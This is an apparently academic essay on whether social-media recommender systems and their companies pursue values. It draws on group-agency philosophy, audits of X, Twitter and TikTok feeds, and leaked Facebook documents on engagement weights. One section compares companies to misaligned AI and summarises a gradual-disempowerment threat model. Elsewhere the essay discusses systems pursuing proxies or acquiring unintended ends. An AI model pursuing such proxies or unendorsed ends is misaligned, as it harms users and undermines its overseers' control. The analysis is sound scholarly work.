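A looser account counts any design choice that favours one outcome over another as a value, including assumptions that the designers never noticed. Predicting comments but not regret would then embed a value, even if nobody had thought about regret. This account captures more of what affects users, but it risks counting every side effect as a value. For example, most scissors suit right-handed people better, but it would be odd to say that scissors value right-handedness.

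Some scholars argue that part of what a feed promotes arises from the software and its users adapting to each other, without any designer choosing it. Suppose that many people watch videos on the bus and finish short ones more often than long ones. The feed starts to favour short videos, so creators shorten theirs. The software then has few long videos in its new viewing data, and little chance to identify who would have enjoyed them. After a year, the app's creators may all believe that a good video lasts less than twenty seconds, although nobody at the company decided this.

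The feed now pursues short videos in the sense that it reliably promotes them, but the experiment with the mouse suggests that they may only be a means. If short videos stopped producing more watch time, and the feed still had enough long ones to learn from, retraining would eventually lead the feed to stop promoting them. The feed promotes short videos to increase watch time, a goal that people at the company chose, just as the mouse goes right to get cheese.

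The cooperating programs in Krueger's game are better evidence that a system can acquire an end that nobody gave it. The researchers rewarded the programs only for the current round, but the programs came to behave as if later rounds counted too. On the looser account, the designers still embedded this end unknowingly because they chose the training method, while on the strict account they didn't, because they had intended the opposite. On both accounts, a system can have an end that nobody endorsed.

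### The ranker, its training process or the company

If there is an agent, it might be the ranker, the ranker together with the process that trains it, or the company that runs both. The ranker alone is the weakest candidate. It has something like beliefs, but if its recommendations stop working, it doesn't change until something else updates it. The instrument view seems right for such a system.

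Together, the ranker and its training process are much more like Pettit's robot, because they correct their own predictions and find new ways to raise watch time when the old ways fail. But they can't question whether watch time is worth raising. If a manager changes the weights, within days the same process will pursue the new target just as well. So at most they form a very simple intentional agent that pursues a value without endorsing it.

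It is also hard to say where the training process ends. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat counts as an agent if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. By the same reasoning, we might include the engineers who check each new version of the ranker and decide which responses it should predict. Adding the managers who set the engineers' goals would then include much of the company.

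A company can replace its ranker's target as well as pursue it. If football clips make people delete the app after a month, managers may notice the loss of users and tell the engineers to stop rewarding the ranker for tonight's watch time. The company has then adapted to an effect that retraining the ranker would not have addressed. A group-agent realist can therefore treat the ranker as part of the company, which is an agent with more general goals.

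It is less clear whether software could also be a member of such an agent. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford put the question on the programme of its 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. A ranker can't knowingly go along with a group's demands, as Pettit's members do. It seems closer to the bakery chain's stock records, except that it also determines what millions of people see.

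A comparison with habits may explain how a company could contain something that pursues an end the company disowns. A man who has sincerely given up sugar may still reach for a biscuit out of habit. But if he has noticed the habit and keeps buying biscuits, we may start to doubt that he has really given it up.

Under the causal test, the same system can contain one agent or several, depending on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which a program called the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and another, called the actor, picks the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one, and they regard both models as accurate. A feed's training process and the company around it may likewise be two agents in a detailed model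 and one in a coarser model.

Their method can also wrongly merge separate agents. When they apply it to a person and a robot with exactly the same goal, it treats all the decisions as those of one agent. It might do the same with a company and a training process if both aimed only at watch time. They would be easier to tell apart if their goals conflicted, for example if the managers accepted less watch time to avoid a fine while the training process kept finding ways to increase it.

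An individualist can also use the choice of variables to her advantage. If she models each manager's decisions, the test may identify several people who would act differently if the facts were different, and no further agent called the company. A realist can reply that the coarser model is also accurate. The test helps distinguish things that adapt from things that don't, but Pettit and his critics already agree that companies adapt. They disagree about whether a company does anything beyond what its members do, which the test can't settle.

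For many purposes, we don't need to decide whether a recommender algorithm has goals of its own. The training process is enough to explain why a feed started to favour short videos, but we have to look at the company, or the people who run it, to explain why the feed was raising watch time in the first place.

### Companies compared with misaligned AI

Stray and colleagues describe alignment as making sure that AI systems do what their designers and users intend, although nobody can specify the right action for every case. A misaligned system might pursue its target in ways its makers never wanted. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that technologists who fear such a system are describing how companies already behave.

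The founders of a chemical company may want to make useful products and earn a living. They set profit targets and pay managers for meeting them, and thirty years later the company meets its targets by dumping waste in a river. A feed that gets comments by starting quarrels fails in much the same way. In both cases, somebody chose a number that usually went along with what they wanted, and an efficient system found ways to increase the number without producing what they wanted. List views a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence, and on that view the similarity is more than an analogy.

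But a company is made of people who, unlike the parts of a ranking program, can object. The driver can refuse to open the valve, and an engineer with doubts about a feature can resign or ring a journalist. Companies also tend to be less single-minded than the machines in such warnings. In the bank whose compliance department undoes what its sales department does, nobody can point to one target that the whole bank pursues at any cost.

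Companies also differ in speed and ability from the AI that many people worry about. A company makes its important decisions in meetings, and courts and competitors can often keep up with it. Even a very powerful company can't outthink everyone who tries to stop it, as many people fear an advanced AI could. If companies are misaligned AI, then people have lived with misaligned AI for centuries. That might be reassuring, although someone who lives beside a river polluted by a company may not think people have managed it well.

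Individualists complain instead that the comparison can hide who did what. If we say that the chemical company was misaligned, we may forget to ask who set the targets and who knew about the waste. An executive accused of polluting a river would probably rather discuss misalignment than their own part in it. The comparison doesn't have to have this effect, since engineers also ask who chose an AI system's objective.

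Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people's ability to restrain companies and states may not last. These institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers and citizens, and they will need them less as AI takes over more of the work. An institution could then gradually stop serving people's interests without any one AI system seizing control. This forecast assumes that companies will replace the people who might have objected, and that owners, customers and courts won't make up for the lost restraint. Feeds already provide a small example of such a replacement, since a newspaper editor can decide not to print a story that would sell, while a ranker that gives comments a weight of 15 will put the stove post at the top every time.

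## Measurements of whose preferences deployed feeds serve

Someone who comments on the stove post may enjoy arguing about the council, or may wish she had never seen the post. The ranker's log is the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers have asked people about the posts in their own feeds and compared the answers with what the ranking put first.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

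Milli, Carroll and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

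The chronological list is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see many angry tweets even without ranking. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Ranked tweets compared with chronological |
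|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People said they liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. This is evidence that a value was being pursued, because the ranking promoted replies, retweets and lingering even where people said they would rather see something else. But it isn't evidence that anyone at Twitter approved of quarrelling.

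Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed people's stated wishes, by sorting each person's twenty or so tweets according to their answers and keeping the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a feed can do what people ask and still be one-sided. (The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them.)

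The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general and, unlike people scrolling normally, they answered questions about every tweet. The chronological baseline also reflects some of the ranking's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

### Users' values and the "For You" feed on X

A person may dislike a post and still think her feed reflects what matters to her. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied whether feeds on X (formerly Twitter) reflect what matters to users. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, recorded how important each considered 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. They looked at which posts from followed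 accounts the "For You" feed tended to promote.

They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the researchers repeated the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). The evidence that X's feed promotes values contrary to its users' own is therefore much stronger for Democrats.

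A post can express a value without being what someone with that value wants to read. For example, a woman who cares deeply about nature may be tired of reading about forests by the evening. One could object to the measurement on these grounds, but the same objection applies to the accounts people follow, where the match was positive.

These survey answers reflect the values users say they endorse, so the negative correlation shows only that the feed promotes different values from those.

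### Feeds that partly match what people ask for

Some results are more favourable to recommenders. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalised news service, compared the topics that 698 users said they liked with the stories they clicked on. For 77% of them, the topic they clicked on most was one they had named. But stated interests were a poor guide to a particular day's clicks, with a hit rate of 11.3% against the 9.1% expected from the available stories. Someone who likes science may still open a story about a local fire because it is near her house.

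*CLEAR* (2026) describes a system on Instagram Reels that recommends videos that match interests users have declared. People liked 11.55% of these videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. They also tapped positive feedback controls 6.4 times as often as negative ones, versus about three times as often for other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video. A ranker optimized only for likes would show more matching videos, while one optimized only for watch time would probably show fewer.

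This comparison is descriptive, and the matching videos may differ in other ways, such as being shorter. But it suggests a way to test Zuckerberg's statement in court that Instagram now focuses on "utility and value". If Meta keeps promoting such videos even though people spend less time on them, that would be some evidence that the company endorses this aim.

In an American poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of people preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% the chronological feed, which may be because ranking suits them better or because they are used to it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes two 2025 experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which participants chose how much weight their feeds gave to each value. The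 resulting feeds differed substantially from the ones ranked by engagement.

### Company profits, bad proxies and users' own behaviour

Suppose a Democrat on X replies angrily to a Republican senator, and her feed then fills with posts by Republican senators. X may do this deliberately because angry people stay longer and see more advertisements. Or its engineers may have treated replies as a sign of interest without foreseeing the quarrels. She may also enjoy the fight more than she would admit in a survey.

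Milli and colleagues cite research finding that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas earlier critics had accused YouTube of leading people to them step by step. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* calls the algorithm's role contested and cites evidence that, after changes around 2019, YouTube steered some traffic away from extreme content and towards mainstream media.

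Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts on X correlated positively with their stated values (0.22 to 0.41 across both parties). Only replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up 6.8% of the responses, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If that weighting still applied, the mismatch came partly from how heavily X weighted replies.

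The evidence for this is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 responses from 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university where they did much of the work, goes too far in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the likes and reposts point to the opposite.

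A post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, also supports the proxy explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his response to the study, in which he said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts written to provoke anger. X had recently given predicted replies fifteen times more weight when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He is only one former executive describing his own product, but if he is right, ragebait fell without users having to change, so their tastes alone can't have caused it. The drop would also suggest that the feed promoted ragebait only because it was predicted to draw replies.

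Replies can be a poor proxy for what users want to see, even when they aren't written in anger. Teenagers interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* said they had engaged with posts out of concern or to support someone, and then saw more of the same material. Their accounts are impressions of how the software worked, not measurements, but a ranker that learns only from responses has no obvious way to distinguish sympathy from interest.

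If X promotes hostile posts because they make money, removing them should cost it money. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tried this without X's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feeds for a week, after three days without changes. A language model identified political posts that showed, for instance, contempt for opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For one group, the extension moved such posts far down the feed, so they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. A second group saw more of them than its own control group.

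The researchers' 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported no significant change in time on X or in the rates at which people liked and reposted. In the published version, according to The Decoder, people whose feeds showed less antidemocratic content spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, though ScienceBlog reports that they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

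So hostile posts probably do hold attention, but X could apparently remove most of them with only a modest loss of attention. This is equally consistent with a company that knows about the loss and won't accept it and with one that has never measured it. The experiment provides little evidence about X's own values, because it measured what happened when its organisers built one of their own values into other people's feeds for a week.

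### Political slant and the owner's opinions

A feed might also serve its owner's politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the posts that X's two settings showed the same users in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. For liberal posts, the figures were 33.0% and 32.0%. The biggest difference was in posts from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

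The slant is older than Musk's ownership of Twitter, so his opinions cannot explain how it began. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that Twitter staff and academics ran with about two million users. They found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though not the political extremes.

In The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, a researcher reports that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, far more than views of other prominent accounts. This suggests that X may have changed its ranking to favor its owner. But a gunman had tried to kill Trump that same day, and the endorsement was itself news, so more people might have read Musk's posts even if nobody had changed the ranking.

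Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi studied TikTok's recommendations with fake accounts to try to exclude the influence of real users' behaviour. According to ČT24's *TikTok při prezidentských volbách v USA stranil republikánům, ukázala analýza* (2026), a Czech television report, they created 323 accounts in three American states, trained some on Democratic videos and others on Republican ones, and recorded what TikTok recommended for 27 weeks around the 2024 election. Republican accounts received 11.5% more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and many of those videos criticised Democrats.

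In a statement reprinted in Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*, TikTok objected that fake accounts don't show how people really use the app. The objection has some force, since a bot has no wishes that a feed could satisfy or frustrate. But real users still affect the result, because TikTok learns from all of them. If attacks on Democrats held more people's attention, or were just more numerous, a ranker with no political aim could produce the same imbalance. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the cause was one of these or a rule inside TikTok.

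### Feeds that change what people choose

All these comparisons treat users' preferences as fixed, whereas the simulated recommenders changed them. To look for such changes in real people, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 24% used the chronological feed, which people get only if they choose it.

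When the researchers moved some of these people to the algorithmic feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who were not moved. The ranking increased use even among people who had opted out of it, which is further evidence that it pursues a value, although the switch had no significant effect on their wellbeing.

It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions but had appeared after only seven weeks. The feed had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

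Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from others in some way the researchers didn't measure.

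If they are right about the accounts, their result helps explain a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. The experiment only tested switching ranking off, and the users had probably had ranked feeds for years.

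Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect on hostility between the parties. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the trend in American society. Both estimates are uncertain (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06), and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study didn't measure how long the effect lasted. The results don't contradict the null findings, because sharply changing how much people see of one kind of post is different from replacing their whole feed.

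Ranking may also change what people post, as when creators shorten their videos to suit a feed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a similar argument about misinformation. If so, chronological feeds would fill with the same material, and an experiment comparing them with ranked feeds would miss that part of the effect. This argument could explain some null results, but it could explain them too easily unless someone measures how ranking changes what people post.

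### Why audits can't settle what anyone intended

These methods differ in which explanations they can rule out:

| Method | Example | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ranked and chronological feeds | Milli and colleagues; Epstein and colleagues | That the choice of accounts alone explains the feed | Whether users' other behaviour, a bad proxy or a commercial aim explains it |
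| Train fake accounts | The TikTok audit | That the account holder's own habits explain the feed | Other users' habits, the supply of videos, TikTok's rules |
| Assign people to a feed setting | Gauthier and colleagues | That different kinds of people choose each setting | Why the ranking favours what it does |
| Reorder feeds from outside | Piccardi and colleagues | That hostile posts have no effect on people | Why the platform ranked them as it did |
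| Change one weight for a random half of users | Needs the operator's help | That users' tastes alone explain the feed | What managers wanted when they chose the weight |

The last method is the best test of a proxy. If X reduced the weight on replies for half its users and the quarrels vanished from their feeds, the weight would clearly have been responsible. Bier's account resembles this test but lacks a published comparison group.

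Even a perfect measurement of whose preferences a feed serves wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions. Two managers could each decide that a reply should count 27 times as much as a like, one because he believes replies are a sign of good conversation, and the other because he knows they are mostly insults and that insults sell advertising. Their feeds would be identical. To distinguish the managers' intentions, an auditor would have to find out what each had been told, and what he did once he knew about the insults.

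## Company records of how feed objectives were chosen

Outsiders rarely learn what a manager knew when he chose a weight. Facebook is a partial exception. In 2021 the lawyers of Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave a large set of its internal documents to US authorities. Many of them concern one decision, Facebook's overhaul of its main feed, the News Feed, in January 2018. (The company has called itself Meta since October 2021.)

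### The aim and the point system

Facebook presented the change as good for its users. In *Hard Questions* (2017), posted the month before, the company said it wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. Mosseri, then in charge of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranking would now give priority to posts that start conversations. Zuckerberg said that passive watching, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook because of the change.

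Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. One employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both motives could be sincere, and they would conflict only if the posts that kept people commenting were bad for them.

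The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, describes an internal note of December 2017 that explains how staff chose its weights in just over a month:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
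| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies but the same ones for likes, reactions and comments.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" qualified but "Happy birthday" did not. From a stranger, the insult earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points and a like earned 0.3.

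To set the weights, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would later write. So the weights partly reflected what users said they valued and partly what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Someone can value comments from her friends and still dislike the posts that attract the most comments.

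A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said it was based on a significant amount of research, and that the company had run three tests on some users before the launch.

At least one employee saw a danger in advance and asked on an internal message board whether counting a reaction five times as much as a like would fill the feed with controversial posts. Colleagues answered that it might, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts that bait people into responding.

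### What the staff found

By Facebook's own measures, the change largely worked. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But Metz describes a later staff note that reported increases in revenue and in the time people spent on their News Feeds. The two records may use different measures, but they leave it unclear how much the company gave up. Users did find posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

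Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites, found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed, and in a memo compared the result to feeding users fast food.

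In April 2019 two other researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties may have wanted to blame Facebook for their own nasty campaigns, and the report gives estimates rather than counts. But several parties in different countries described the same incentive, and staff had found a similar one among publishers.

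Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which are older than Facebook. That is surely true, but the researchers had claimed only that the change rewarded people for being divisive.

### Which fixes the company accepted

Much of the trouble came from reshares. A "deep reshare" reaches someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted it. The ranking also contained a boost that staff called "downstream MSI". If the software predicted that a post would collect comments and shares as it passed from person to person, it moved that post up the feed. Staff proposed several changes between 2019 and 2020:

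| Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spread deep reshares less widely | Facebook did this in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| Cut the downstream boost for posts about civic matters and health | Facebook did this in the spring of 2020 |
| Cut the boost for all posts | Zuckerberg was open to tests but refused a launch that would noticeably reduce MSI |
| Reduce the weight of "angry" reactions | Facebook cut it to 1.5 points, and in autumn 2020 to zero |

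In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg. She wrote to her colleagues afterwards that he didn't think they could "go broad" with it, and that they wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

One could argue in his defense that MSI was supposed to measure good conversations. If he still believed it did, he was protecting the aim he had announced in 2018. But early tests on civic and health posts had shown that cutting the boost reduced false content, and Stepanov was there to propose a remedy for it. He probably understood that keeping the boost would do some harm, and decided how much engagement he would give up to prevent it. The memo doesn't show how serious he thought the harm was.

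*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook post, describes a month-long trial of three restrictions in countries at risk of violence, including removing the downstream boost for all posts. Staff planned to judge each restriction by its effect on misinformation and inflammatory posts, as well as on MSI and how often people opened Facebook.

Safety concerns also don't fully explain why angry reactions were given a weight of zero. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that the decision was based on a finding that posts with these reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. But according to a July 2020 document, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

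Executives gave a different account of the company's priorities. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said that the employees who develop its apps have goals for safety and objectionable content as well as engagement, and that it wouldn't consider a team successful if engagement and problematic content both rose. Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said the company had never prioritised engagement over safety. Her statement is hard to reconcile with Stepanov's memo, unless "safety" doesn't cover false and divisive posts. The fix for civic and health posts shows that the company didn't always put engagement first. In August 2021 Facebook also announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had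 concluded that relying on engagement did more harm than good for such topics.

### How far the documents can be trusted

Harvard's archive of the Facebook leak holds more than 800 documents dating from 2016 onwards, according to GIJN, an association of investigative journalists. That is a small part of what a company of Facebook's size writes in those years, and the leaker wanted to expose the company's failings. The archive might therefore lack a memo in which an executive gave up revenue to protect users, even if one exists.

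A former Facebook employee who had worked on harmful content told Platformer that most of the leaked papers are posts and comment threads from the company's internal social network. Anyone could post there, and many who did had no part in the decisions they discussed. Haugen's lawyers removed most of the names, so readers often can't tell whether a post came from a senior engineer or a new recruit.

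*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a Facebook employee's presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee accepted that people use Facebook less without ranking, but argued that ranking makes friendship less meaningful, because you lose nothing by adding people you barely know if the feed hides their posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, so the presentation doesn't show that Facebook knew its ranking was bad for friendship.

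Stepanov's memo is better evidence because she was reporting a decision made at a meeting she attended, though only her side of it is public. The note on the weights is better still because it set out the figures the company was about to use. French would say that these two documents record the company's decision procedure, whereas the presentation records a member's opinion. The procedure also involved people other than engineers, since an internal Facebook memo says that public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking.

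### Meta's documents in the Los Angeles trial

Lawyers also select documents. At the February 2026 trial, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about Meta's strategy for attracting teenagers and "tweens". Attracting young users is a different aim from keeping them online for longer, and the document with Instagram's "milestones" concerns only time online. It gives averages for the whole platform, so it doesn't show what anyone planned specifically for teenagers.

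Zuckerberg testified that Facebook used to set goals for time spent. Mosseri's 2018 statement to CNN that the company was "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing meaningful interactions supports this. But according to Cameron and colleagues, Zuckerberg had earlier denied to Congress that increasing people's time on their feeds had ever been Facebook's goal. His two statements conflict unless he meant something narrower by "goal" in the earlier one, which is a reason to be cautious about his claim that the milestones were only forecasts.

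One way to tell a forecast from a goal is to see what happens when the company misses it. The milestone was probably a forecast if Instagram could have slipped to 38 minutes without anyone having to explain why, and a goal if managers would have moved engineers onto the problem or a team's pay would have suffered. Facebook told the Senate that managers' ratings of their staff determine pay but don't depend on any single metric, which is consistent with either. Meta also had a reason to care about the number, because it had warned investors for years that its revenue might suffer if users became less engaged.

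The email about beauty filters, if genuine, would make it hard for Zuckerberg to say that nobody had objected, though it doesn't show that its author was right about the filters.

### What X's published code shows

X has published the code of its ranking system, which Facebook hasn't done. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to release the code within a week and update it every month. It appeared on 20 January, and a guide by the developer nisalrenuja (2026) dates the next major update to 15 May.

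In the May version, xAI, Musk's AI company, describes a system that collects posts from accounts a user follows and from the rest of X. The system ranks them by the usual weighted formula, using predictions from a model with the same design as the company's chatbot Grok. The company says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" and most other rules that engineers had written. The model instead learns what to show from the user's past engagement.

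X's own description confirms that it still ranks posts by predicted engagement. People at X still choose which responses the model predicts and how much each one counts, though the description could suggest that nobody there decides what the feed favours any more. It is now harder for an outsider to trace a result to a decision. If an engineer writes a rule that promotes videos, anyone can find it in the code. But if the model learns to promote videos from millions of users' histories, the code contains no such rule, and possibly nobody decided to promote them.

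Code describes precisely what a system does, if it matches the version actually running, but unlike a memo, it doesn't record what the people who wrote it hoped for or had heard. Twitter's 2023 code showed how heavily the company weighted replies, but not why. Facebook's surveys and message board at least show that staff hoped for conversations and that one employee worried about quarrels.

### Chosen ends, tolerated effects and surprises

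Facebook's managers chose some of what the feed promoted. They wanted more comments and more original posts, so they assigned points to encourage both. When they decided that angry reactions should no longer help a post, they changed the points those reactions earned. This fits the view that the ranking software is an instrument, since it kept ranking posts by whatever score its operators defined.

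It is less obvious that MSI was the company's ultimate goal. In April 2018 staff found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones. According to the note that Metz describes, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September it was using a mixture of the two in 11 countries, although Zuckerberg had justified the original change by saying that watching video passively was bad for people. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to Facebook, and that ranking public content would work better.

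Facebook seems to have treated meaningful interactions as a means of increasing use, since it kept that objective where it had this effect and diluted it elsewhere. Among these records, this is the best evidence that the company is an agent with a stable end of its own. Facebook could answer that people in some countries mainly want news or video from it, and that giving them what they want is consistent with the original aim. But the note describes the problem as a loss of daily users, not as Indian users finding their feeds less meaningful. Still, the company didn't pursue use regardless of the consequences, since it cut the boost for civic and health posts.

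An individualist can explain the same pattern through Zuckerberg, who has run the company throughout, and through employees who knew what he cared about. The adjustments in India count slightly against this, because nothing in the published accounts suggests he made them himself. The realist would have stronger evidence if Facebook kept the same priorities under a new chief executive whose own priorities were different.

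The boost for posts outside civic matters and health is a different case. Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted false stories to spread, but after April 2020 their spread was no accident. Zuckerberg knew about the boost and kept it because removing it might reduce engagement. His decision is evidence of his priorities, and of the company's if it counts as the company's decision. We learn little from it about the software, which would have ranked posts with or without the boost.

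Some effects seem to have been unplanned. The employee who asked about emojis foresaw more controversy, but no published document suggests that anyone expected a Polish party to rewrite its posts, or knew that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. The party changed its posts because its campaign team noticed that the ranking rewarded certain posts. The two researchers reported this shift in April 2019, but the documents don't show how many of the people who could have changed the ranking read their report.

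## Experiments on how people ascribe minds and blame to companies and algorithms

Defenders of group agency appeal to how people ordinarily talk about companies, as when someone says that Facebook wanted more comments. Pettit relies on our habit of holding companies to their word, and List's indispensability argument starts from how we explain what companies do. Their opponents answer that such talk is metaphor, or shorthand for what certain people want. That is partly a claim about how speakers use words, so psychologists can test it.

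Researchers can also study blame, which needs a target. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, people took out their anger with BP on petrol stations that carried its name. As the philosopher Shoemaker (2019) points out, BP had sold those stations years earlier, so the anger hurt independent owners. People struggled to find a better target, and the anger soon faded. Shoemaker finds this puzzling because it seems clear that a company can deserve blame.

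### Which mental states people ascribe to a company

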